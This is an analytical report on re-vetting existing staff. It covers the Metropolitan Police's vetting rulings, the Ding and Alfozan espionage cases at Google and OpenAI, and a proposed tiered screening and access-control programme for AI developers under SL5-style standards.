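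The ruling left the Met with officers it would not put back to work and could not dismiss. Its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said in the Metropolitan Police's *Commissioner law ruling leaves policing in a hopeless position* that they would stay on "vetting special leave", which he called "a ridiculous waste of public money but the least bad option". The force had begun its re-check without a settled, lawful way to deal with those who failed. By the Met's account, police leaders had known about the gap for more than 20 years. An employer needs to settle this question before re-vetting its staff. Otherwise, if it learns something alarming about an employee, it may have to either pay them to stay at home or restore their access.

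### New rules and a partial victory on appeal

The government closed the gap with the Police (Vetting) Regulations 2025, which came into force on 14 May. Officers now have a legal duty to hold clearance. If a force withdraws an officer's clearance, the officer is dismissed without notice, subject to an appeal to a three-person panel. The Met later confirmed the first dismissal under these rules and said it was considering 84 more cases, according to Police Professional's *Don't copy MPS on skipped hearings, forces told* (2026).

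The Met also appealed against the part of the High Court's ruling that let reviewers consider unproven allegations only in exceptional circumstances, and won in January 2026. In *R (Lino Di Maria) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), three Court of Appeal judges held unanimously that a misconduct panel decides whether something probably happened, whereas a vetting reviewer estimates what might happen in future. The reviewer can do that without proof of any particular event, provided the suspicion is based on objective evidence and not "mere speculation".

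This makes sense as a matter of probability, because several independent allegations, each too weak to prove alone, can together make a serious risk quite likely. But it depends heavily on the allegations being independent. Di Maria claimed that one of the complaints against him had come from his former partner's line manager, and he believed the two were in a relationship. If he was right, that complaint should have carried much less weight than one from a stranger. Only a fair hearing is likely to settle such a point, so the court's wider view of the evidence makes the safeguards more important.

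The Met won on the legal point and presented the outcome as a victory. But the decision to remove Di Maria's clearance remained quashed on the other grounds, and the force had to review his case again under the new rules. Almost three years had passed since it first told him it was reviewing his vetting.

### What the Met had skipped

In the same month, the Met published Operation Jorica, a review of its own past hiring. The Met had hired more than 5,000 officers and staff without the required background checks between 2018 and 2023, and could not confirm whether another 17,000 had received the right checks, according to Daily Maverick's *UK's Met police failed to properly vet thousands of officers* (2026). Part of the reason was a government target for recruiting more officers. The review described the Met as under "considerable pressure", according to the London Assembly's *Met under ‘considerable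 pressure’ over its vetting processes* (2026).

The Met had created a new group of grandfathered staff while trying to deal with the old one. People who joined in 2020 had passed a weaker check than the rules required at the time.

A panel set up partly to improve diversity had also overturned 114 rejections of applicants between 2019 and 2023, and 25 of those people later committed misconduct or were accused of a crime. The panel admitted one of them, Cliff Mitchell, despite an earlier allegation that he had raped a child. He was later convicted of rape. The rate looks very high, but it combines proven misconduct with accusations, and it would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for recruits who passed in the normal way.

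The re-check that followed was small. The Met reviewed 730 vetting cases and found that it needed to vet 39 people again, according to STV News' *Two serial rapists among police officers not properly vetted*. It had picked these people out because something was wrong with their original checks, but it still cleared most of them (23). Eight faced possible dismissal, six cases were still open, one person had resigned and the Met had sacked another for a different reason.

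The Independent's *Poor vetting let serial rapists work in Met Police* attributed crimes or misconduct by more than 130 officers and staff to vetting failures over the past decade. But in its review, the Met called it "extremely difficult to establish a causation chain" between the changes to vetting and the harm. Some of those people would presumably have passed a proper check because they had not yet done anything wrong.

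Inspectors reviewing the Met's integrity arrangements rated its vetting "requires improvement" in July 2026. They praised its efforts to remove officers who had lost their clearance but were worried about those who resigned. Since May 2024 the Met had normally dropped the misconduct hearing when an officer resigned during an investigation for gross misconduct. Without a hearing, the officer does not go on the public list of people barred from policing. The Met was supposed to put a note on the Police National Database instead, but one of the five such cases the inspectors examined had no note, so another force could have hired that person without learning of the investigation.

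The inspectors also questioned how evenly the Met treated its staff. In 2023, the Met's own analysis had found that the force was more likely to refer Black and ethnic minority staff to its professional standards department. The analysis made 22 recommendations, and the force had carried out only five by the time of the inspection. A re-check that starts from past referrals will reproduce any bias in them.

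Totals for the whole clean-up are hard to interpret because they combine different reasons for leaving. HeadTopics' *Met Police Culture Reform* gives 1,800 departures since 2022, but these include poor performance, failed probation and people who left during an investigation, as well as misconduct and vetting failures. Far fewer lost their jobs because they failed a vetting review. The Eisenhower administration's count of "security risks" had the same problem.

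In November 2026 Gillian Fairfield, who led an independent review of the Met's reforms, counted tougher vetting among the changes that were working (LondonLovesBusiness, *Met Police still institutionally racist, misogynistic, homophobic and fear the press*). She also found that the force had not yet built a "fair and trusted" system for misconduct and vetting, and that too many staff were unwilling to report colleagues because they expected nothing to happen (Davis and Lithgow, *Key findings from Fairfield Review as ‘systemic issues’ remain within Met Police*). This reluctance is a practical weakness as well as a moral one, because Operation Assure depended on people having complained.

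Police Scotland did not re-vet the officers and staff it inherited when eight regional forces merged to form it in 2013, and some had no vetting record at all. In October 2023, inspectors recommended that everyone hold at least the basic clearance for recruits. *Police watchdog raises vetting concerns* (Fraser, 2026) reports that three years later, after two cases of serious sexual violence by officers, the inspectors wrote to the chief constable to ask why this was taking so long. One of the two officers, Campbell Petrie, committed his offences between 2006 and 2023, starting seven years before the merger.

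## 2023 to 2026: vetting and espionage cases at AI developers

Governments faced the problem of vetting existing staff decades before AI developers did. Much of what outsiders know about how AI developers handle it comes from news reports and two criminal cases, one against a Google engineer and the other against an OpenAI engineer.

### Stricter checks from 2024

In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had stepped up their vetting of both staff and applicants, amid fears that China might use them to spy. Saxena, who summarised the report for the news site Asia Financial, wrote that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital was also asking its portfolio companies to screen employees more closely. The mention of existing staff suggests that neither Google nor OpenAI simply exempted the people it had already hired. But the summary does not describe the checks, which for those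 people could have meant a proper investigation or, as for most civil servants under Truman, a search for their names in files. The summary names no other AI developers, so it is no evidence about Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

Private firms now sell this kind of screening. One of them, Strider Technologies, collects data on the methods foreign agencies use against companies, such as Chinese "talent plans" that recruit scientists and engineers from abroad, often for high pay. Its system flags people who need a closer look. A link to a talent plan is a fairly specific warning sign. Ties to certain countries are a much broader one, but a security analyst told the Financial Times that simply maintaining them could make someone vulnerable to exploitation.

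The analyst may be right, but that test would flag a large part of the workforce, almost all of them loyal. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article republished by Mint, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that American laboratories can protect national security with risk-based vetting and still recruit the world's best researchers.

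The companies also train staff to notice spies. In one OpenAI training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends a parent who works there at a San Francisco playground and starts asking about work. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards after meetings, in case someone has compromised the cleaners. It also warns employees about spies who offer sex or romance. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings.

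This training is cheap and probably worthwhile, because it might keep a loyal employee from later becoming a spy or accidentally giving something away. It does nothing about an employee who was working for a foreign service from the start, who would attend the same session and learn what colleagues have been told to look out for.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several technology companies before Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said that he copied confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. A later version of the indictment put the number at more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training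 models, not the model weights.

Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts the prosecutors' evidence that a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered to make him its chief technology officer. He visited the company in late 2022 and began joining its meetings with investors. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large AI models. A Zhisuan document mentioned his experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it look like he was at the office.

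In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, Ding downloaded the material to his own computer. The FBI arrested him the following March, more than 21 months after the first upload. The first indictment charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors later added more counts, including economic espionage (stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government).

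In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the case "a calculated breach of trust".

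In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Chhabria let the theft convictions stand and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

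Several news reports since August have still described Ding as stealing for China, which goes further than the ruling. The difference matters to anyone designing a vetting check, because a search for agents of a foreign state could easily miss an engineer who wants to found a start-up.

Vetting on a fixed schedule would have worked poorly in this case. Google hired Ding in 2019, three years before the first upload, and nothing in the case suggests that he was planning a theft then. A five-year reinvestigation would have fallen due in 2024, after he had left. Prosecutors said that he applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme in late 2023, so even a service that detected the application immediately would have alerted Google months after he had finished uploading. Badge records would have been misleading on the days when the intern had his badge.

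The uploads were a better warning sign. Few loyal employees have a reason to move hundreds of confidential files to a personal account over a year, so flagging such transfers would have produced far fewer false positives than searching for people with Chinese connections. A re-check in 2023 that compared employees' declared outside interests with Chinese company records might also have found Zhisuan.

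### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices swept an executive conference room in San Francisco. It found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of the television. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and the company's dealings with government. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reported that someone had installed the recorder about two days earlier.

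OpenAI said it used its own AI models to trace the recorder's origin and identify the employee who planted it. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He had joined the company in July 2025.

The criminal complaint rests on several pieces of evidence. Alfozan allegedly used a workplace tool to ask where OpenAI's leaders and outside partners met. Between 24 and 30 September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build, hide and remotely control an audio recorder. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it, according to KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). After finding the recorder, OpenAI installed the room's first camera, which filmed him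 on 5 October entering and looking behind the television. Around the same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, identification and a similar recorder.

OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it could evade detection through its encryption and the way it sent data. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) found the same model on sale at Amazon for $24.

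Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, calls the employee's return to the room on 5 October a continued breakdown in security. That may be unfair, because OpenAI had already removed the recorder and installed a camera, and may have left the room accessible on purpose to see who came back. It was also coordinating the date of his dismissal with the FBI. During those nine days OpenAI cut off his network access, took back his equipment and put him on leave, but it has not published the order of these steps. Still, if the complaint is accurate, a suspect brought a second recorder into the building.

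### A narrow charge

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The complaint did not explain what he meant to do with any recordings. His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the government had not accused him of acting as a foreign agent. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

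Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the Alfozan case to foreign threats to American technology. Prosecutors opposing bail in October called Alfozan a danger to national security and told the court about his Saudi contacts. Investigators had found frequent messages on his phone with a member of the royal family who wanted to recruit him for a Saudi AI venture. A court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a Reuters article republished by NDTV.

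Some of the other evidence looked weaker. Prosecutors told the court that "a member of the Saudi military" had paid for Alfozan's wife and son to fly home after the arrest, according to The National's *Prosecutors call Saudi suspect and ex-OpenAI worker Abdulrahman Alfozan 'an ongoing danger'* (2026). Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, identify the payer as a naval officer and the wife's brother-in-law. The defence said that the family had booked its one-way tickets before the arrest, that the wife's permission to stay was running out, and that Alfozan was about to start parental leave. It said the electronic devices in his home monitored the heating, the water and the cat's litter box.

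The Saudi consulate offered to cover his entire bond. The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, compared the offer to a "complete blank check" and kept him in custody.

By late November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI throughout September. They alleged that the employee had made transcripts with AI and uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). He denied stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia.

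If the dates are right, most of these recordings cannot have come from the device behind the television, which was there for only about two days at the end of the month. A sweep of the conference room would not have found a phone or recorder that an employee carried into meetings. OpenAI's investigators had recovered no files from the hidden device's memory card, so in October it might have seemed that little had leaked. The company's statement that it had no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data could still be true, but it did not cover what people said in meetings.

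Yet in November prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence of spying, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, although they said the engineer had trade-secret material on his computer. Tse ordered his release on 24 November on a $1 million bond, with a curfew and an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The next day prosecutors asked the court to reverse the decision, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

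### Whether an entry check could have helped

Alfozan joined OpenAI after the reported tightening of 2024, so he was not a grandfathered employee by that standard. If the allegations are true, re-vetting everyone hired before 2024 would have missed him.

A check of his identity and history would have found degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Berkeley and five years of work at Meta. He had been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020 and was close to becoming a citizen.

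A deeper check would have raised questions about his ties to Saudi Arabia. He was listed as a partner at a venture capital firm in Riyadh, which he had joined at around the same time as a Saudi prince. His lawyers said he had travelled between America and Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years. In a recent podcast he said he planned to build up expertise in America and then go home, a plan he said followed advice from Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The American government's guidelines would have required an adjudicator to consider all this as possible foreign influence.

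But he had been open about much of it, and none of it is wrongdoing. Someone who grew up in Dammam has good reasons to fly to Saudi Arabia four times a year, and plenty of engineers abroad hope to work in their own country eventually. An employer that rejected all of them would lose many loyal people. It would be more proportionate to hire such a person and limit what they could access, though limits on computer access would not have kept a recorder out of a meeting.

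There is also no public evidence that a foreign service recruited him, before or after he was hired. The recordings prosecutors have described date from September 2026, 14 months after he started. A physical search exposed him, and vetting seems to have played no part.

### Open access inside OpenAI

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that staff had been warning its leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

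Their main complaint was that each employee could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could read technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on Slack, a messaging service. Three of the five said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools.

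These accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom may have left on bad terms, and cover several years in which the company changed a great deal. OpenAI's reply disputed how serious the problem was more than whether it existed. The company said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. It also said it now regularly reviews its internal tools under Dane Stuckey, who became its head of information security in October 2024.

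Two break-ins at OpenAI give the complaints some outside support. In 2023 a hacker took details of the company's GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which means every employee could have read the same details. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.

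In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models. An intruder who can get in this way doesn't need to recruit an employee. Anthropic described the data involved as including business contacts and basic account records.

Broad access makes late vetting much harder. If most engineers at a company can read most of the code, the company must either vet nearly all of them deeply or accept that a lightly checked employee can learn a great deal. The FBI faced the same choice before 2001. OpenAI seems to be moving towards tighter controls. One person told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

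Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, doubts that companies will go far enough. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is intense. This is one former employee's opinion, but the Metropolitan Police made a similar choice when it skipped background checks to meet a recruitment target.

### Claims that spies are already inside

Some people believe that foreign agents have already infiltrated AI laboratories. After Alfozan's arrest, Randy Watt, who runs a firm that sells threat assessments to companies, told the Wall Street Journal that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He gave no evidence for the number, and he has a commercial interest in companies worrying about spies. Trump administration officials have alleged that some Chinese nationals at technology companies share secrets with Beijing.

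In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". People familiar with the memo described it as a warning about what China could do, which is a more modest claim than the title and easier to defend. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, argued in an interview reported by Mint that a spy can learn a lot without stealing a model, just by finding out what a company is working on and with whom. That is plausible, and recordings of executive meetings would contain that kind of information. But her argument is about the damage a spy could do, and is not evidence of how many spies there are.

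Neither of the two court cases has established that a foreign government placed or recruited someone at an AI developer. The best precedent is the case of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee whom a jury convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he took hundreds of thousands of dollars for passing on private information about users connected with the kingdom's critics. A foreign state has therefore paid an insider at an American technology company at least once, for information that was probably worth much less than a frontier model.

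At least one state has probably tried the same at an AI developer, and a successful agent would not appear in court records. But even an accurate estimate of the number of spies would do little to help find them. If Watt were right about a company of 6,000 people, six of them would be spies, or one in 1,000. At that base rate, about 200 loyal people were flagged for each spy in the National Research Council's example.

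## How an AI developer could vet staff it already employs

Most proposals for vetting staff at AI developers borrow the government's idea of access tiers, with deeper checks for more sensitive posts. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out one of the more detailed versions in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They drafted it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that took advice from security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, among others.

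SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest of five levels that RAND proposed in 2024 for protecting model weights. A developer at this level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

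### Five sensitivity levels

Under the standard, a developer gives every post a sensitivity level from 1 to 5, based on how much access it gives to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. Level 1 covers ordinary office access, and level 5 covers the custodians of model weights. The developer reviews these levels every year and whenever a post's duties or access change significantly.

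Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's security questionnaire but limited to sources a private employer can lawfully consult. Checks and obligations then increase with the level.

| Level | Checks | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | disclosure form | confidentiality, acknowledging monitoring |
| 3 | disclosure form | reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
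| 4 | form and interviews | notice of travel, dual authorisation |
| 5 | form and interviews | special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

Monitoring increases too, from occasional criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest levels to close monitoring of how custodians use restricted systems.

The level 3 obligations might have helped with Linwei Ding, who prosecutors said hid his involvement in two Chinese companies from Google. He would have had to declare that involvement or break a written agreement, and an employer can act on a broken agreement more easily than on a suspicion of theft.

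The developer rescreens staff every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a higher level or whose monitoring raises a concern. A level 5 employee who spied for two years would face at least one rescreening in that time. Under a five-year cycle, the chance of facing one would be 40%.

Even this schedule would probably not have helped with Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI. His first rescreening would have been due in August 2026 at level 5, a month before the alleged recordings, or in January 2027 at level 1.

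The standard also requires dual authorisation for sensitive actions, partly because private vetting is weak against sophisticated adversaries. At least one level 5 custodian must take part in any operation on the weights, and software or split cryptographic keys enforce the rule. Only level 5 staff may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping two people there day and night takes 336 hours of work a week, or 8.4 full-time jobs of 40 hours, so a site staffed around the clock would need at least nine authorised people.

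### What the standard leaves open

The standard's personnel controls contain no transition rule for grandfathered staff. They build on a control in the US government's general catalogue of security measures that requires an organisation to screen people before authorising their access and to rescreen them later. Serving employees already have access, so a developer could decide that they only need rescreening and count the time until it is due from the day it adopts the standard. A custodian hired under the old rules might then handle model weights for another 13 months before being checked.

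A stricter reading is more sensible. SL5 requires an internal network with no outside connections, and a developer could treat entry to that network as new access that requires a full first screening. Old and new staff would then face the same check when the developer moves its weights onto the network. Employees who already have valuable knowledge but stay outside the network would still not face this check.

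The check also has to go further back than the FBI's reinvestigations did. If an employee was never properly checked, the developer's first "rescreening" has to cover the years before they were hired.

Thiergart and colleagues leave the safeguards for interim access and the criteria for adjudication to a separate framework document. They also ask for advice on how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and on whether the monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois law. They are most unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5 without government help.

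The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a working draft of the screening control, adds a second route in which the government investigates and adjudicates under its own authority. In it, the Task Force calls vetting at the highest levels "an active area of research", so it has evidently not settled what a custodian's check should contain.

### Judging contacts instead of nationality

A developer could instead restrict staff by nationality, as American export law already does to some extent. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its best models, according to Khawam and Schnabel. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. It also shut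 out its own foreign employees, whatever their record. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Khawam and Schnabel want vetting to depend on a person's access and conduct. Most staff would need only a check of their legal status and a search of official lists. People who work with unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with biological or cyber attacks, would have their "substantive contacts" reviewed. This term comes from arms export rules and covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. The few who could move model weights or disable a model's safeguards would need something close to a government clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, adapted federal guidelines and continuous vetting.

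Individual review is fairer than a ban on foreigners and probably more useful. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, so a ban would exclude a large share of the people who build the models. But "continuing contact" with a country's nationals could describe an engineer who phones her parents every Sunday. The reviewer has to distinguish those calls from contact with someone who offers her money or wants to know about her work.

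Foreign contacts also matter for citizens. Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes were all Americans, and a review that covered only foreign nationals, as export law does, would have skipped them. A developer should therefore ask the same questions of everyone at the same level.

### Clearances and security levels

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, describes two ways to bring government vetting into AI laboratories. The government could extend formal clearances to researchers in sensitive roles, or it could use selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The second option would cover people who never handle classified information, presumably including most of a developer's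 staff.

Gekker and colleagues recommend updating checks periodically or when an employee's access to sensitive information changes significantly. Only periodic checks are sure to reach grandfathered staff who already have the widest access.

RAND's levels help a developer decide how much vetting it needs, because each level is based on the adversaries it should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels from model weights to the methods behind them. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, and includes an insider-threat programme. Levels 4 and 5 address state intelligence services, so they apply to a planted agent backed by a government. Measures at those levels include vetting to government standards, isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

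A company that wants to find agents recruited before it hired them is therefore aiming at the two most expensive levels. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a laboratory could protect its weights to level 3 in about a year and to level 4 in two or three years, but level 5 would take at least five years and active government support. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 looks optimistic by comparison.

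### Help from the government

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, by 3 October, to help secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, describes the effort as voluntary.

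The agencies could meet the deadline without vetting anyone, because the memorandum makes help with vetting optional. It also doesn't require them to announce the partnerships, so outsiders may not learn what each one covers. Khawam and Schnabel, who wrote after the Commerce Department lifted its controls, still treated vetting help as a possibility. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further and proposes a national programme to reach that level, with personnel security as one part.

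The government could add information that no employer can buy, such as whether an applicant's former supervisor works for a foreign intelligence service. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that it could withhold the sensitive evidence and give the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect sources, but a current employee could lose their job over an accusation that neither they nor their employer had seen. Truman's loyalty boards had the same weakness. A developer could reduce the risk by asking the government to arrange an independent review of the evidence, and by treating a recommendation as a reason to limit access but not as proof of disloyalty.

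### A programme for 5,000 employees

Suppose a laboratory of 5,000 people has vetted new staff lightly for years, and 400 employees can copy its model weights. The numbers in this example are invented, except those that follow from the SL5 intervals.

The laboratory first decides what will happen to people who do not pass, since the Metropolitan Police began its re-check without a lawful way to deal with those who failed. Before announcing the programme, the laboratory also preserves its access logs and blocks bulk copying, because a spy who heard about the vetting could otherwise copy everything within reach and resign.

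The developer then grades its job positions. Managers have to justify each person's ability to copy the model weights, and most of the 400 turn out not to need it.

| Level | Posts | People |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | staff who can copy or move model weights | 50 |
| 4 | staff who run unreleased models without safeguards, system administrators, the vetting team, top executives | 250 |
| 3 | other researchers and engineers with sensitive code or methods | 1,200 |
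| 2 | engineers on released products | 1,500 |
| 1 | everyone else | 2,000 |

The developer would vet the vetting team and the 50 custodians first. Hanssen used the FBI's own database to monitor one of its investigations, and a hostile person in the vetting office could do the same for an accomplice. Starting with the custodians would reverse the order the FBI followed in the atomic programme.

### Checking identity again

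Identity is the cheapest thing to check and one of the least ambiguous. Gekker and colleagues report that North Korean operatives have obtained IT jobs at American companies with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps company laptops running so that a worker abroad appears to be in the country.

Someone hired this way could easily have passed a criminal-record check, because the record belonged to a real person with no convictions. They would also pass a second check under the same name. The laboratory therefore has to establish that the person doing the work is the person in the records. It asks each employee to come to an office with original documents, compares their face with images from the hiring interviews, and contacts universities and former employers through addresses it has found itself. It also compares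 the employee's login locations with where they claim to live.

An operative abroad would find it very hard to attend such a meeting, and a stand-in would struggle to discuss last month's work with the team. Loyal people will sometimes fail these checks too, perhaps because they changed their name when they married or lost a diploma in a move. Unlike with a failed polygraph, another document or a phone call can usually clear up the problem.

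This step is most useful for remote staff and contractors. It would not have flagged Ding or Montes, who worked under their own names. Cases like Ding's need different checks from cases like the North Korean operatives', although Gekker and colleagues cite both as examples of infiltration.

### Checks, interim access and decisions

Next, the laboratory runs records checks with each employee's consent and within the limits of employment law. It compares the new disclosure form with the original job application, court records and company registers, including foreign ones where it can.

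Vetting for the 300 people at levels 4 and 5 also includes interviews. If investigators speak to each employee and three references per employee, they will have 1,200 interviews to do. Six investigators who each complete and write up two a day would need 100 working days, or about five months. The custodians account for only 200 of those interviews, which the team could finish in less than four weeks.

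Meanwhile the laboratory gives everyone at level 5 interim access. Any operation on the weights needs two people from different teams, and managers rotate the pairs to make collusion harder. These limits apply to the whole group, so they don't mark anyone as a suspect, unlike the stalled polygraph cases that turned CIA officers into "ghosts". The laboratory also sets a deadline for completing each check, which Congress did not do for the atomic programme in 1946.

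At first nobody has passed the new check, so the laboratory cannot yet meet the SL5 rule that a vetted custodian take part in every operation. Requiring two unvetted people for each operation is a weaker safeguard, but a thief would still have to deceive or recruit a colleague. Recruitment is possible, as when Marta Rita Velazquez recruited Montes.

Suppose vetting raises a question about 30 of the 300 people. Almost all 30 will be loyal, because spies are so rare. Two adjudicators who did not investigate the case judge the facts of each case against written criteria. They can clear the employee, attach conditions such as reporting foreign travel, lower the employee's level or end their access. They should read the original documents as well as the investigator's summary, because the vetting report on police sergeant Lino Di Maria contained restrictions that nobody had adopted.

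An employee who stands to lose access receives the concerns in writing and has a chance to answer them. They can then appeal to someone outside their chain of command who can re-examine the facts. If the appeal fails, the laboratory offers them a post at a lower level when possible. Seven in ten of its posts are at levels 1 and 2, but few would suit a specialist in training large models, who may see the offer as a polite dismissal.

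Some people will resign before their vetting is decided, as thousands did under Truman. The laboratory should review what they had access to and what they copied, whatever reason they give for leaving, but it should not record them as spies.

If the first round of vetting flags few employees, it may be because few pose a risk or because the check is missing people, as the National Research Council suspected of the Defense Department's polygraph tests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts a low number of flagged individuals as evidence of safety if the vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong. It also recommends reporting security violations whether or not anyone meant harm, which is a better measure because it doesn't require anyone to guess at motives. For high-risk roles, it suggests a summary of pre-hiring checks. A developer with grandfathered staff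 should add how many people in those roles were never checked before hiring.

After the first round, the laboratory would have to do between about 3,300 and 4,600 rescreenings a year under the SL5 intervals, depending on how many of the 5,000 people were due every 18 months rather than every 13. Most would consist of a form and a records search. If the laboratory cannot do that many properly, it would do better to lengthen the interval at level 1 than to let the custodians' checks become a formality.

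### Limiting access without judging anyone

The main alternative to vetting is to spend the money on making theft difficult for everyone. If no employee acting alone can copy model weights, the developer doesn't have to decide whether someone with a cousin in Shanghai is a security risk. These limits also hinder hackers who have stolen an employee's password.

Restricting access can greatly reduce the risk from hostile staff. If one employee in 1,000 is hostile and 400 people can copy the weights, the expected number of hostile people with that access is 0.4. Reducing the group to 50 lowers it to 0.05. To get the same reduction from screening alone, the laboratory would need a check that caught seven out of eight hostile employees. The test in the National Research Council's example caught eight out of ten spies, and it would have wrongly flagged about 64 of the 400 people.

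This assumes that spies are no more likely than anyone else to keep their access, which is optimistic. An agent sent to obtain the weights will try hard to be one of the 50, and may be good at the job. Cutting access therefore makes deep vetting of the remaining custodians both cheaper and more worthwhile.

Technical limits can protect the weights even from custodians. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in enclaves that run only tested and signed code, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave, though they have not settled what that limit should be. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the connection allowed one megabit per second, copying them out would take about six months. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, so somebody would still have to control who handles the drives.

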